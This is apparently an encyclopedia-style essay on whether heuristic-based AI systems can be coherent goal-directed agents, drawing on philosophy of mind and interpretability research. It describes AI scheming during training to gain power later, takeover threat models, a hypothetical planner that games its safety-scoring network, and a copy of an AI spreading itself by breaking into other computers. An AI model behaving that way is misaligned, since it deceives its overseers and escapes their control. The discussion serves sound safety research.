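# Whether systems made of many different mechanisms can be coherent goal-directed agents

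## The question and the terms it depends on

A system is goal-directed when it acts to bring about an outcome and changes its means when circumstances change. People do this, many animals seem to, and so do some machines. None of them needs a single part that holds the goal and plans for it. A trained neural network, a nervous system or a committee can consist of many different parts, many of them rules of thumb that work in some situations and fail in others. Whether such a system can pursue a goal coherently is an old question about animals and organisations. It has become a practical question for artificial intelligence (AI) because a well-known group of arguments about the dangers of advanced AI is based on treating it as an agent with goals.

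### A program in a maze

Suppose a program steers a robot mouse through mazes by three rules. The mouse follows the left wall, turns towards the smell of cheese when there is one, and backs out of dead ends. In the mazes the programmer tried, the mouse reached the cheese 99 times in 100. Does the program want the cheese?

Each rule is a heuristic, a shortcut that gives good results in some situations without working out consequences. Together the rules form a bundle of heuristics, with no general procedure behind them. The program's policy, the mapping from what it observes to what it does, comes entirely from these three rules. A second program could reach the same cheese by search. It would hold a map, generate possible routes, measure each one and take the shortest. In the programmer's mazes both programs nearly always reach the cheese, so the success rate alone is poor evidence about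 which kind of program is running or whether it wants the cheese.

Interference gives better evidence. We can move the cheese or block a corridor and see whether the mouse still reaches the cheese. *A phylogeny of agents*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this test to ant colonies, which find new routes to food although each ant follows only simple rules. The three-rule mouse also passes, up to a point. It responds to a blocked corridor as it would to any dead end, by backing out and continuing along the wall. By the definition above, it is goal-directed with respect to changes of that sort.

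But following the left wall works because all the walls in the programmer's mazes connect, so a walker who keeps to one wall eventually passes along every corridor. If the mouse starts beside a free-standing block of wall, out of range of any smell, it circles the block until its battery dies. It is then off distribution, meaning in a situation unlike those in which people built or observed it. The searching program, given an accurate map, leaves the block and walks to the cheese. With a wrong map it might do no better than the three rules, so search doesn't guarantee success in unfamiliar situations either.

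### Three senses of coherence

People who argue about whether AI systems will be "coherent" often mean different things by the word. At least three properties go under it.

Preference consistency means that a system's choices do not contradict one another. Suppose the mouse chooses between two cheeses by taking the stronger-smelling one if their smell scores differ by more than 3, and otherwise taking the larger. Brie scores 10 for smell and 1 for size, cheddar 8 and 2, and gouda 6 and 3. The mouse takes cheddar over brie and gouda over cheddar, because the smells are close and size decides. But it takes brie over gouda, because their smell scores differ by 4, so its choices form a circle. If the mouse started with brie and gave up a crumb for each swap, after three swaps it would have brie again and three fewer crumbs. Economists call this a money pump. Each half of the rule looks sensible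 on its own, which is why combinations of heuristics are likely to produce such circles.

Unity of purpose means that a system's parts and successive actions do not undo one another's work. The mouse lacks this unity when the cheese is just behind the end wall of a dead-end corridor, because the smell rule takes the mouse in, the dead-end rule backs it out, and the smell rule takes it in again. So does a person who keeps making and dropping the same resolution without ever changing the method.

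Error consistency means that repeated attempts at a task fail in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, built a measure of its opposite. They run one fixed model on the same task many times and split its average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance from the average result to the right one, and variance is the scatter of single results around that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error (bias squared plus variance), so it runs from 0 to 1. A mouse that always stops 4 cm past the cheese has a bias of 4, no variance, and a score of 0. A mouse that stops 4 cm short of the cheese half the time and 4 cm past it the other half has an average position at the cheese, so its bias is 0 and its score is 1. The total error is 16 in both cases.

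A system can easily have one of these properties without the others. The mouse in the dead end has no unity of purpose, but its error consistency is perfect because it fails identically on every run. The mouse with circular tastes in cheese may still have three rules that work well together whenever there is only one cheese to find. A town council can rank its projects without contradiction while the roads department lays asphalt that the water department digs up a month later. A good player of rock-paper-scissors picks moves at random, because any pattern would help the opponent. That player loses in a different way each time, even though every part of the effort is directed at winning.

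The point about random play comes from a comment on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 critique on the forum LessWrong. The critique itself objects that a broken model which gives the same answer to every question counts as extremely coherent on this measure. One of the "Hot Mess" paper's authors replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that other notions of coherence also matter for AI safety. That seems right. The measure is a good one for the consistency of errors, but the score doesn't settle whether a system's parts work towards one end.

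The same confusion affects an earlier survey. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) asked a small group of scientists to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by coherence. Hoping to make the question clearer, he phrased it three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being a "hot mess" of self-undermining behaviour. The last phrasing is about unity of purpose. The first two favour anything with a simple goal, so a thermostat does well and a person with a dozen unrelated projects does badly, even if the projects never conflict. The scientists who ranked the same list by intelligence largely agreed with one another, but the coherence rankings varied widely. Sohl-Dickstein suspected that his subjects had interpreted the question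 differently.

### The coherent optimizer

A coherent optimizer consistently chooses whatever best serves one stable objective. The usual formal model is the expected-utility maximizer. It assigns every outcome a number, its utility. For each available action it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total:

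EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome given action) × U(outcome)

Suppose a mouse that maximizes expected utility is standing at a junction. The left corridor offers a 90% chance of a small cheese with a utility of 10, for an expected utility of 9. The right corridor has a door that often jams, and offers a 30% chance of a large cheese with a utility of 40, for an expected utility of 12. The mouse goes right. If the door gets worse and the chance drops to 20%, the right corridor's expected utility falls to 8, so the mouse goes left, even though its utilities haven't changed.

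If there is also an oilcan, fetching it lowers utility by 2 units and raises the chance of opening the door to 95%. Fetching the can and then going right is worth 0.95 × 40 − 2 = 36, far more than taking either corridor without it. The mouse therefore fetches the oilcan, even though it has no built-in preference for oilcans.

Arguments about advanced AI often start from the maximizer, partly because money, computing power and not being switched off help with a great many goals, so maximizers with very different utilities would have reason to pursue all of them. Sohl-Dickstein, who doubts the conclusion, summarizes the common argument: AI becomes as intelligent as the smartest humans and then much more so; such machines are extremely effective at achieving whatever goal they have; and if the goal is even slightly wrong, the result is disaster, because seizing power is a useful intermediate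 step in many plans. He says the claim about effectiveness contains a hidden assumption that the machines will be supercoherent, meaning that they will behave much more coherently than any human or human institution. Hägele and colleagues likewise point out that the scenario requires systems that "remain coherent optimizers over a long horizon", as well as a wrong objective.

There are decent reasons to start with this model anyway. It yields conclusions without any knowledge of how a system works internally, so it can be applied to systems nobody has built yet. It also has a theorem behind it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent can rank every pair of options, never ranks them in a circle, and meets two further conditions on how it treats gambles, then its choices maximize the expected value of some utility function. An agent with circular preferences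 can lose resources through a series of trades, each of which it prefers to make. So one might expect capable systems, or the people who train them, to eliminate circular preferences.

The theorem is about choices, though. It doesn't show that anything inside the system multiplies probabilities by utilities, or that every capable system can rank every pair of options. It is also easy to find a utility function that fits behavior already observed. If shuttling in and out of a dead end has a utility of 1 and everything else has a utility of 0, the stuck mouse maximizes utility perfectly. Describing a system as a utility maximizer is informative only if someone fixes the utility function in advance and that function then predicts choices nobody has yet seen.

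### The Sphex wasp

The digger wasp *Sphex* has long been the standard example of sham purpose, in contrast to the maximizer, the standard example of real purpose. The engineer Dean Wooldridge gave the classic account in 1963. The wasp paralyses a cricket with her sting, drags it to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and goes in again. Wooldridge wrote that this once happened forty times. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mechanical near-intelligence, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for thirty years, partly to ask whether people might be sphexish too, only less obviously.

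In *The Sphex story*, the philosopher Fred Keijzer (2013) checked the original observations and found that they had never supported the tale. The forty repetitions come from the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published them in 1879. Fabre also reported a second colony of the same species, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts. Around 1900 the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the test on a related wasp, which broke the loop on the fifth attempt, and on later days after four and then seven repetitions. Wooldridge's probable source, a popular biology book of 1931, gave the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's. Wooldridge left out that result and Fabre's name, and few of his readers in cognitive science would have known where to check.

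The most systematic test that Keijzer found was part of a five-year study by Jane Brockmann, published in 1985. She tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey to as many as fifteen positions around the nest. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times. Ten stopped repeating it and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

The repetition may also have a use. Walter Teschner, who studied digger wasps in the 1950s, noticed that some of them use the trip inside to turn round, which puts them in position to grab the prey. Brockmann thought the fixed routine was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that jams easily in the tunnel.

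Digger wasps can be flexible away from the burrow entrance. In 2025 the University of Exeter described a field study in Surrey of caterpillar-hunting digger wasps. Mothers keep track of up to nine nests at once, dug in bare sand among hundreds belonging to other females, and only 1.5% of 1,293 food deliveries went to another female's nest. When the researchers swapped in a larger caterpillar at the first feeding, the mother waited longer before bringing more and started other offspring in the meantime. A wasp getting stuck when its cricket is moved is a failure at one step of a long routine. It is weak evidence about the other steps, much as the mouse circling a free-standing wall is weak evidence about how it does in ordinary mazes.

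Keijzer offers two guesses about why the story lasted. The first is that it suits both people who think insects have no minds and people who think all minds are machines. The second is that it shows an animal under an experimenter's complete control, and there is some evidence that people stop seeing a thing as an agent once someone controls it. If the second guess is right, one vivid failure can reverse a judgement about agency while barely changing what anyone should expect the wasp to do next.

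### Being an agent, and being predictable as one

The two remaining questions, which are easy to confuse, are whether a system is an agent and whether calling it one helps predict what it will do.

The first question depends heavily on definitions. *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that "agent" has no commonly accepted formal definition. SJ Beard, who writes on AI safety, doubts that agency is a natural kind, a category that reflects how the world is rather than one people construct to serve their interests. Some definitions require an explicit goal or a planning process inside the system. Others are based only on behaviour. Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what a system will do by assuming it acts rationally on beliefs and desires, comes close to merging the two questions.

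These questions are still worth keeping apart because their answers can differ. Few people would call a thermostat an agent, yet we can predict its behavior very well by assuming it is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, until someone holds a match under the sensor. A stranger in a railway station is an agent by any definition, but we can't predict from that alone which train the stranger will board. We would also need to know the stranger's goal and have some idea of what the stranger believes about the timetable.

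Arguments about dangerous AI mostly depend on the predictive claim holding in untested situations, meaning that a system will keep steering towards the same outcome there. A bundle of heuristics might do that without meeting a strict definition of agency. It might also count as an agent under a looser definition, such as Joe Carlsmith's idea of messy goal-directedness, and still stop steering towards that outcome in a new situation. The mouse example shows that the accuracy of a goal-based prediction can depend on the range of situations. "It is after the cheese" correctly predicts where the mouse ends up 99 times in 100 in the programmer's mazes, but wrongly predicts that it will leave the free-standing wall. Someone who knew the mouse's three rules would predict its behaviour correctly in both cases.

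## The case that heuristic internals undercut arguments from agency

Most arguments that advanced AI might take power from people depend on a claim about goals. The philosopher David Thorstad lists the steps of a common version in *What power seeking theorems do not show*: there will be strong incentives to build powerful, agentic systems; systems with the aims their developers intended will be much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy; some of these flawed systems will seek power over humans; and eventually humanity will lose control altogether.

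Sohl-Dickstein doubts such arguments because he expects very intelligent machines to behave incoherently. Another objection starts from what researchers find inside trained networks. At its strongest, it goes like this:

1. The claim that a system will seek power is a prediction about situations it never met in training. It assumes that the system has a goal in training and keeps that goal in the new situations.
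2. Training rewards good behaviour only in the training situations. A bundle of heuristics can supply that behaviour, and researchers have found context-bound heuristics in trained networks.
3. Heuristics that look purposeful together in training need not lead towards any particular outcome elsewhere.
4. So purposeful behaviour in training is poor evidence of a goal that carries over.
5. Without other evidence, the prediction that the system will seek power lacks support.

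This argument undercuts a belief without showing that it is false. Suppose a wall looks red, and you then learn that a red lamp is shining on it. You have lost your reason for thinking the wall is red, but it may be red anyway. Similarly, a network full of heuristics might still end up seeking power.

### How a language model subtracts

Arithmetic is the clearest example of a bundle of heuristics in a language model. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave four models problems such as "226 − 68 =" and traced which parts of each model produced the answer. To test a part, they replaced its activity with that from an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed.

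In Llama 3 8B, the model they describe in most detail, a few components copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the end of the problem. Neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer. A neuron here is a small unit whose activity depends on its input, and which raises or lowers the scores of possible next words, including numbers. Roughly:

score(158) = sum over neurons of (activity of the neuron) × (its weight on 158)

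About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) are enough to compute the correct answers. Nikankin and colleagues sorted these neurons by what activates them. One neuron responds when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to remainders (for example, when the first number is even), to patterns of digits, or to two identical numbers. These categories covered 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

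Such rules can pick out one answer when their effects are added together. Suppose three simplified neurons each add one point to certain numbers. One adds it to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number ending in 8, and another to every number that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. Each neuron adds a point to many numbers, but only 158 gets all three. The number 168 gets only two because it divides evenly by 7, and 165 gets two because it ends in 5.

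Silencing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems where that type applied by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. The other types still pushed towards the right answer. Silencing the neurons that matched a particular problem, across several types, did much more damage. More neurons applied to the problems the model failed than to those it solved, so the failures didn't come from having too few applicable heuristics. The neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on the failed problems. The researchers concluded that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorized answers.

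Later work makes the parts look less unrelated. A neuron that responds to the answer's remainder needs input that already carries some information about the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a possible source of that information in three models of similar size. These models encode a number as a position on a line and on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. Adding then means moving around each circle, like turning a clock hand. On the ten-number circle, starting at 6 and moving 8 steps ends at 4, the last digit of 14. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers' rotations, and they said this might be one of several methods.

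Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that help to add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. The neurons form groups, and each group works out the sum on one dial. Silencing the 28 neurons cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while silencing every other neuron of that kind in the layer cut it only to 86%.

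The heuristics are also less tied to context than they first appeared. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that models use a shared set of heuristic neurons for arithmetic written in symbols, as word problems and as Python code. When a model solved an addition or subtraction problem in words or code but failed on the same problem in symbols, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt corrected more than 97% of the failures.

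*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides this literature into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp. Newer results suggest that the two camps are partly describing the same neurons. A neuron that responds to even sums follows a narrow rule, but it is also part of a general clock-like procedure for addition. Finding narrow parts therefore doesn't show that a network lacks a general procedure, and the 2024 study supports premise 2 less strongly than it first seemed. The study still shows that many small contributions can add up to competent behaviour. But these models are small by 2026 standards, and subtraction involves no goal, so we can't infer from this example whether heuristics for pursuing a goal would keep working together in a new situation.

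### Belrose and Pope against goal realism

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the AI researchers Belrose and Pope (2024) applied the idea of learned heuristics directly to goals. They argued against the fear of scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. One reason to expect scheming is a counting argument that the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith set out. Very many long-term goals would give a system a reason to behave well in training as a ploy, while far fewer goals would make it behave well without an ulterior motive. The conclusion is that, other things equal, training should produce a schemer. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives a recent example of the same kind of argument, that goals compatible with human survival make up only a tiny part of the space of possible goals.

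Belrose and Pope parody this reasoning by applying it to a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible sums of two four-digit numbers. Nearly all the functions that fit those 992 problems get most of the others wrong, so the reasoning predicts that the network will fail on new sums. In practice, such networks generalize. Networks that fail in this way exist, and they are often close to the good ones. When other researchers deliberately trained for bad generalization, they got networks that were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones, whereas ordinary training reached 98.5% on new examples. Counting the functions that fit the training examples is therefore a poor guide to which one training will select.

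Goals might be a special case if a network kept its goal in a separate slot and the rest of the network served whatever the slot contained. It would then make some sense to ask which of the many possible goals was in the slot. Belrose and Pope reject the view that goals are basic to explaining behaviour in this way, which they call "goal realism". In their alternative, goal reductionism, an AI learns "a bunch of contextually-activated heuristics" and people may then describe the resulting behaviour as the pursuit of a goal.

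One of their reasons is that a network able to serve any goal would have to learn and keep information that is useless for its actual task, and forgo shortcuts that the task allows. Training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from separately trained modules.

Another reason is that even an explicit inner objective may not help much in predicting behaviour. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, a second network estimates each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If the system considers enough plans, it will find ones that fool the second network, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. It won't start blackmailing the hospital's managers.

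I don't need to be a patient to see the problem with calling that objective irrelevant.

The planner reliably picks whatever its second network scores as safe, so anyone who knew how that network scored plans could predict the endless cleaning. A prediction based on the label "avoid lawsuits" would fail. The example is a good reason not to name a system's goal after its training task, but a weaker reason to ignore inner objectives.

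Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They also call it a major open question which learned patterns will gain influence in which unfamiliar situations. These claims are hard to reconcile, because whether a system schemes depends partly on the answer to that question. Belrose later explained that the section on goal realism was "an argument in the alternative", meant for readers who still thought some form of counting argument could be saved.

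### One goal per task, or one goal for all tasks

The LessWrong essay *Two Tales of AI Takeover* accepts that future AI systems will have goals but argues that they are unlikely to have the kind that takeover stories need. It starts with a rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it. If we place the rat six steps away, we expect it to walk six steps, because we assume it is trying to reach the lever.

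On this account, a system has a goal when its parts push towards the same end, at least within some set of situations, and it gets round obstacles to reach that end. An ant infected with a certain parasite fails the first condition over a whole day. It forages for itself, but every night it climbs a blade of grass, where a grazing animal may eat it and so complete the parasite's life cycle. A cactus fails the second, because it grows its spines even in a greenhouse with no animals to deter. AI assistants are likely to meet both conditions, since developers train them to finish a user's task even when something goes wrong.

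But two claims about such an assistant are easy to run together:

- For every task, there is some outcome that the system pursues.
- There is some outcome that the system pursues in every task.

A system that pursues a goal in each task doesn't necessarily have a lasting goal across all of them. Every trip a taxi driver makes has a destination, but the trips don't all end in the same place. Similarly, an AI assistant might plan days ahead, setting reminders so that a user gets to a meeting next Thursday, and then work on a scientific question for someone else, without having any lasting aim of its own.

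*Two Tales of AI Takeover* examines two stories that depend on the second claim. In one, a system behaves well in training for the sake of a long-term aim. In the other, it comes to value reward itself and takes control to secure more of it. Both require a preference that stays the same across tasks and extends beyond the end of each one. The author finds the published arguments for expecting such preferences weak, but admits that the counterarguments aren't conclusive either.

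A commenter on the essay pointed out that one badly worded prompt might give a single copy of the system a dangerous goal, and that copy could break into other computers and set up the same prompt there. The goal would then persist even though training never made it permanent. So the distinction weakens the two stories but doesn't rule out takeover by a system whose goals depend on context.

A broader argument, also from LessWrong, is that the "strong coherence" of an expected-utility maximizer may be an unnatural form for intelligence. Evolution selected animals for reproductive success, but it produced creatures that value play, friendship and love for their own sake, more strongly in some contexts than in others. Shard theory, which Pope helped develop, similarly describes learned values as influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. If training works like this too,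 it may never produce a coherent optimizer. A system with many such values would also have no obvious reason to turn itself into one, because it would have to give up some of what it values.

Critics replied that a capable system might notice that its values conflict and make them more consistent to get more of what it wants. It might also build a separate machine that is a coherent optimizer. The evidence from evolution doesn't help much against these replies, because animals have had little opportunity to redesign their own minds or build new ones.

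### Three conclusions

People draw at least three conclusions from heuristic internals. These conclusions rest on different premises and weaken the argument about power to different degrees.

The claim that the system has no goals does the least to weaken arguments from agency. Finding heuristics isn't enough to establish it. It also requires defining a goal as something more than a pattern in behaviour, such as a stored description of the desired outcome. Even Belrose and Pope don't go this far, and they later wrote that they had not meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. Even under such a definition, a bundle of heuristics that reliably led to the system gaining power would be just as dangerous.

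A more damaging conclusion is that the system's goals cannot be separated from its skills. This needs evidence that the machinery that sets the system's goals also makes it competent. The argument that goal slots are inefficient gives some support, while the arithmetic studies give almost none. If the conclusion is true, it is a mistake to imagine swapping one goal for another while the skills stay fixed, and counting possible goals becomes much less meaningful. We may still be able to predict the system's behavior from its goals, though, as in the cases Carlsmith calls messy goal-directedness. A surgeon's wish to save patients may be mixed up with years of habit and training, but we still expect the surgeon to try to save someone with an unfamiliar injury.

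The conclusion that the system's goals cannot be extrapolated is the one that would really undercut the argument about power. It requires premise 3 and the claim that we have no other good evidence about what the heuristics would make the system do in new situations, but no view about what goals are or where a network stores them. However, it undermines reassuring predictions as well as alarming ones, because good behaviour in training would then be weak evidence about behaviour after deployment. That makes it awkward for Belrose and Pope, whose parody works only because networks usually generalize well. They could reply that behaviour generalizes and goals are just our summary of it. But then a system that had learned to pursue a goal in training might well keep acting as if it had that goal elsewhere.

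### Replies to Belrose and Pope

Carlsmith welcomed the essay but disputed its claim to have covered the main arguments for scheming. Counting and simplicity arguments leave out the path that training takes from one version of a network to the next. His report also contains two arguments that take this path into account. In one, a network picks up a long-term goal early on because the goal happens to go with high reward, and starts to scheme once it understands that it is in training. In the other, training moves a network to the nearest goal that earns maximum reward, which may be a schemer's goal. Carlsmith accepted that the variety of goals that could lead to scheming plays some part in both arguments, but argued that they deserve separate treatment.

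He also defended a loose kind of counting argument. Suppose Bob ate out on Saturday in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If that is all we know, a Chinese restaurant is a good guess. Learning that Bob recently went golfing, in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses, shouldn't change the guess much. Similarly, if networks avoid one kind of failure that could happen in many ways, that doesn't by itself show that they will avoid another. It would help to know why they avoid the first and whether the reason also applies to scheming.

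Others objected that the parody is wrong to count functions. According to a comment on a companion essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, defenders of the original argument such as Evan Hubinger never meant to do so. They give more weight to simpler possibilities, which correspond to more settings of a network's parameters. That weighting correctly predicts that networks will generalize, so the parody doesn't refute an argument based on it. The weighting doesn't settle whether the simplest goals that fit the training are ones people would want, and the two sides still disagree about that.

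Carlsmith gave the example of buying a plane ticket because he wants to go to New York. He has in mind both the goal and how the ticket serves it, which an account that treats goals only as summaries of behaviour might leave out. He expects that an AI which reasons about explicit goals as strategic humans do would have goals in a fairly full sense, whatever its parts look like. But he conceded that if models turn out to be goal-directed only in a much thinner sense, scheming becomes "a way weirder hypothesis".

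## The case that goals are patterns in behaviour, whatever produces them

A friend who knows that Carlsmith wants to be in New York on Friday and has bought a ticket can predict that he will go to the airport, without knowing anything about his brain. In Dennett's theory of mind, a system has a goal if treating it as having that goal reliably predicts what it does. A mixture of mechanisms can produce behaviour that is predictable in this way, just as a single mechanism can, so finding heuristics inside a network would not be evidence that it lacks goals.

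### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Suppose you are playing against a chess computer and want to predict its next move. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies you could use, which he calls stances.

To predict a machine's behaviour from the physical stance, you would find out the state of every part and use the laws of physics to calculate what the currents will do next. This should always work in principle, but nobody could do it for a chess computer in time to play the game.

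The design stance ignores the physical details and assumes that the machine will work as its makers intended. If you had the program, you could go through it line by line to work out the machine's move, whatever chip was running it. The method fails when the hardware breaks. In Dennett's example, anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring, but you need physics to predict what it will do when full of liquid helium.

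The intentional stance has four steps:

1. Treat the computer as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe. It receives every move, so credit it with knowing where all the pieces are.
3. Work out what it ought to want. Its purpose is to win, so credit it with wanting checkmate and, as a means to that, wanting to keep its pieces.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those desires, given those beliefs.

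If the computer could take your knight but would lose a rook a few moves later, you predict that it will leave the knight alone, without knowing how the program detects the danger. Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical position have any merit, so the intentional stance often can't single out one move and mostly works by ruling out the bad ones. You start by assuming that the program is perfectly rational and lower that estimate as needed. Against a weak program, you might assume that it sees only two moves ahead.

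Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) describes a stranger chess computer, built in the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each either on or off. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next tick, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. These rules determine everything that happens in the grid, so someone taking the physical stance can predict it perfectly. Yet some groups of cells behave like objects. A five-cell "glider" moves diagonally across the grid, and an "eater" destroys gliders that run into it.

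In principle, someone could build a general-purpose computer out of such pieces and run a chess program on it. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing version of the computer would take about 10 trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres wide. Anyone who realized what the machine was doing could predict its next output by working out white's best move, instead of updating trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. This shortcut is risky, because the program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the machine mid-game, but it takes far less work.

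### Why Dennett calls the pattern real

Dennett's critics often took him to be saying that goals are a convenient fiction, and he had given them some reason to. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his 1987 description of a view he saw emerging among philosophers, that strictly speaking there are no beliefs or desires, though talk of them is "practically indispensable". *Real Patterns* defends a position between that view and the view that beliefs are objects in the head.

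He starts with a picture made of 900 dots, in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. "Ten black, ten white, and so on" takes far fewer. If noise flips some of the dots at random, an exact description must also identify the exceptions, and with an efficient code its length is roughly:

bits = length of the rule + 900 × H(n)

H(n) = −n log₂ n − (1 − n) log₂(1 − n)

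Here n is the fraction of dots flipped, which ranges from 1% to 50% in Dennett's pictures. Listing the exceptions takes about 73 bits at 1% and about 730 at 25%, which is still fewer than the 900 bits of the full list. At 50% it takes all 900, and the stripes are gone. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it", so a pattern can exist before anyone notices it.

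"It is trying to checkmate me" is a short description that predicts many of a chess opponent's moves, with some errors. Dennett contrasts this with saying that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but only because we already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit. The utility function that rewards the stuck mouse for shuttling in and out of its dead end is likewise chosen to fit behaviour we already knew about.

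Dennett's argument also leads to multiple realizability, the possibility that different mechanisms produce the same mental or functional property. He imagines Martians who can predict human beings particle by particle. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and correctly predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But if that is all they see, they miss that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Likewise, Dennett says, understanding a petrol engine requires realizing that various devices could serve as its spark plugs. If a desire is a pattern in what a system does, anything that produces the pattern has the desire.

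On Dennett's view, the pattern in behaviour would be there even if no equally orderly process inside produced it. Jerry Fodor held that there is such a process, in which beliefs are sentences in a language of thought written in the brain. Dennett considered some version of that hypothesis likely in 1981, but he insisted that it was separate from the claim about behaviour.

To show how, he made striped pictures in two ways. In one, a program printed perfect stripes and then added noise. In the other, it scattered black dots most densely around five positions, then repeatedly chose a column of three dots and gave all three the majority colour. Fairly sharp stripes appeared, although no step drew an edge. Dennett thinks the order we see in people's beliefs and desires might similarly be "the statistical effect of very many concrete minutiae". The arithmetic neurons in Llama 3 8B fit this description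 quite well.

### Bennett's unity argument

Dennett is willing to apply the intentional stance to thermostats. Jonathan Bennett sets a stricter standard in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*. Chemistry could in principle explain each of an animal's movements more deeply and precisely than its wants do. We often don't know the chemistry, but Bennett would find it sad if that were our best reason for talking about wants. He argues that a goal can show what a set of actions have in common when no description of the machinery does.

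A thermostat fails this test. We could say that it does what it can to keep the room near 68 degrees, or that its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. Both descriptions cover the same behaviour, but the second explains all of it without reference to a goal, so Bennett concludes that the first is false. He would say the same of a chameleon if one simple link between a fly's position and the direction of the chameleon's tongue explained every catch.

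Now take an animal that gets food by running, digging, swimming and keeping still, in response to many different sights, smells and sounds. These episodes share no one kind of sensation or movement. What they share is that the animal had evidence that some action would get it food, and it took that action. Bennett calls his requirement the unity condition. A system genuinely has a goal only if:

- some set of its actions fits a single description, on which it did each time what it thought would achieve that goal; and
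- no single mechanical rule covers the same set.

A mechanical rule, in his sense, links one kind of stimulus to one kind of movement, perhaps with a few adjustable settings. The condition comes in degrees. A single mechanism rules out the goal, a handful are weak evidence for it, and thousands are strong evidence.

Donald Davidson took this to mean that an animal could stop counting as having desires because scientists had discovered how it works. Bennett replied that what matters is whether there is a single mechanism, whether or not anyone knows about it. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies might still catch them intentionally. Bennett is willing to deny that the creature has any intention if one kind of stimulus always triggers one kind of movement, but he accepts that it can meet the condition if it makes the same movement in response to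 a wide variety of clues.

Bennett therefore treats having different internal mechanisms as part of the case for attributing a goal, as long as those mechanisms lead to the same outcome. He makes the point against Descartes, who called reason "a universal instrument" and thought a machine could never contain enough separate organs to match it. Bennett replies that any universal instrument must be a collection of particular ones. Descartes had no idea how small the working parts of a brain are, and may have assumed that two mechanisms could not share the same matter.

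### The mouse again

The smell rule alone would not give the three-rule mouse a goal by Bennett's standard, because it links one kind of stimulus to one kind of movement, as with the chameleon's tongue. With all three rules, "it is after the cheese" covers several kinds of stimulus and movement with no common mechanism. That is a weak case for a goal, and it looks weaker still because we could state the rules in a few lines.

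Dennett would treat this as a betting problem. A gambler who always bets on the cheese does hardly any calculation and rarely loses in the programmer's mazes. One who works through the three rules, corridor by corridor, never loses but takes much longer. Both have found a real pattern, and which is more useful depends on how much a wrong bet loses and how long the calculation takes.

Suppose we gave the mouse 300 rules, so that it could swim across water, gnaw through cardboard, wait for a cat to leave and follow other mice to food. Few people would want to work through all those rules, but the description "it is after the cheese" would be just as short. If the rules still brought the mouse to the cheese in most mazes, that description would be much more useful than before, because the mouse would have so many different mechanisms.

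The mouse whose program searches a map is the clearest planner of all, and it also meets Bennett's condition. Its program has one general procedure, but Bennett counts kinds of stimulus and movement, not procedures. The mouse turns left in one maze and right in another, and what those turns have in common is that each is on the shortest route to the cheese, a description that already mentions the goal.

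### A machine that looks up its answers

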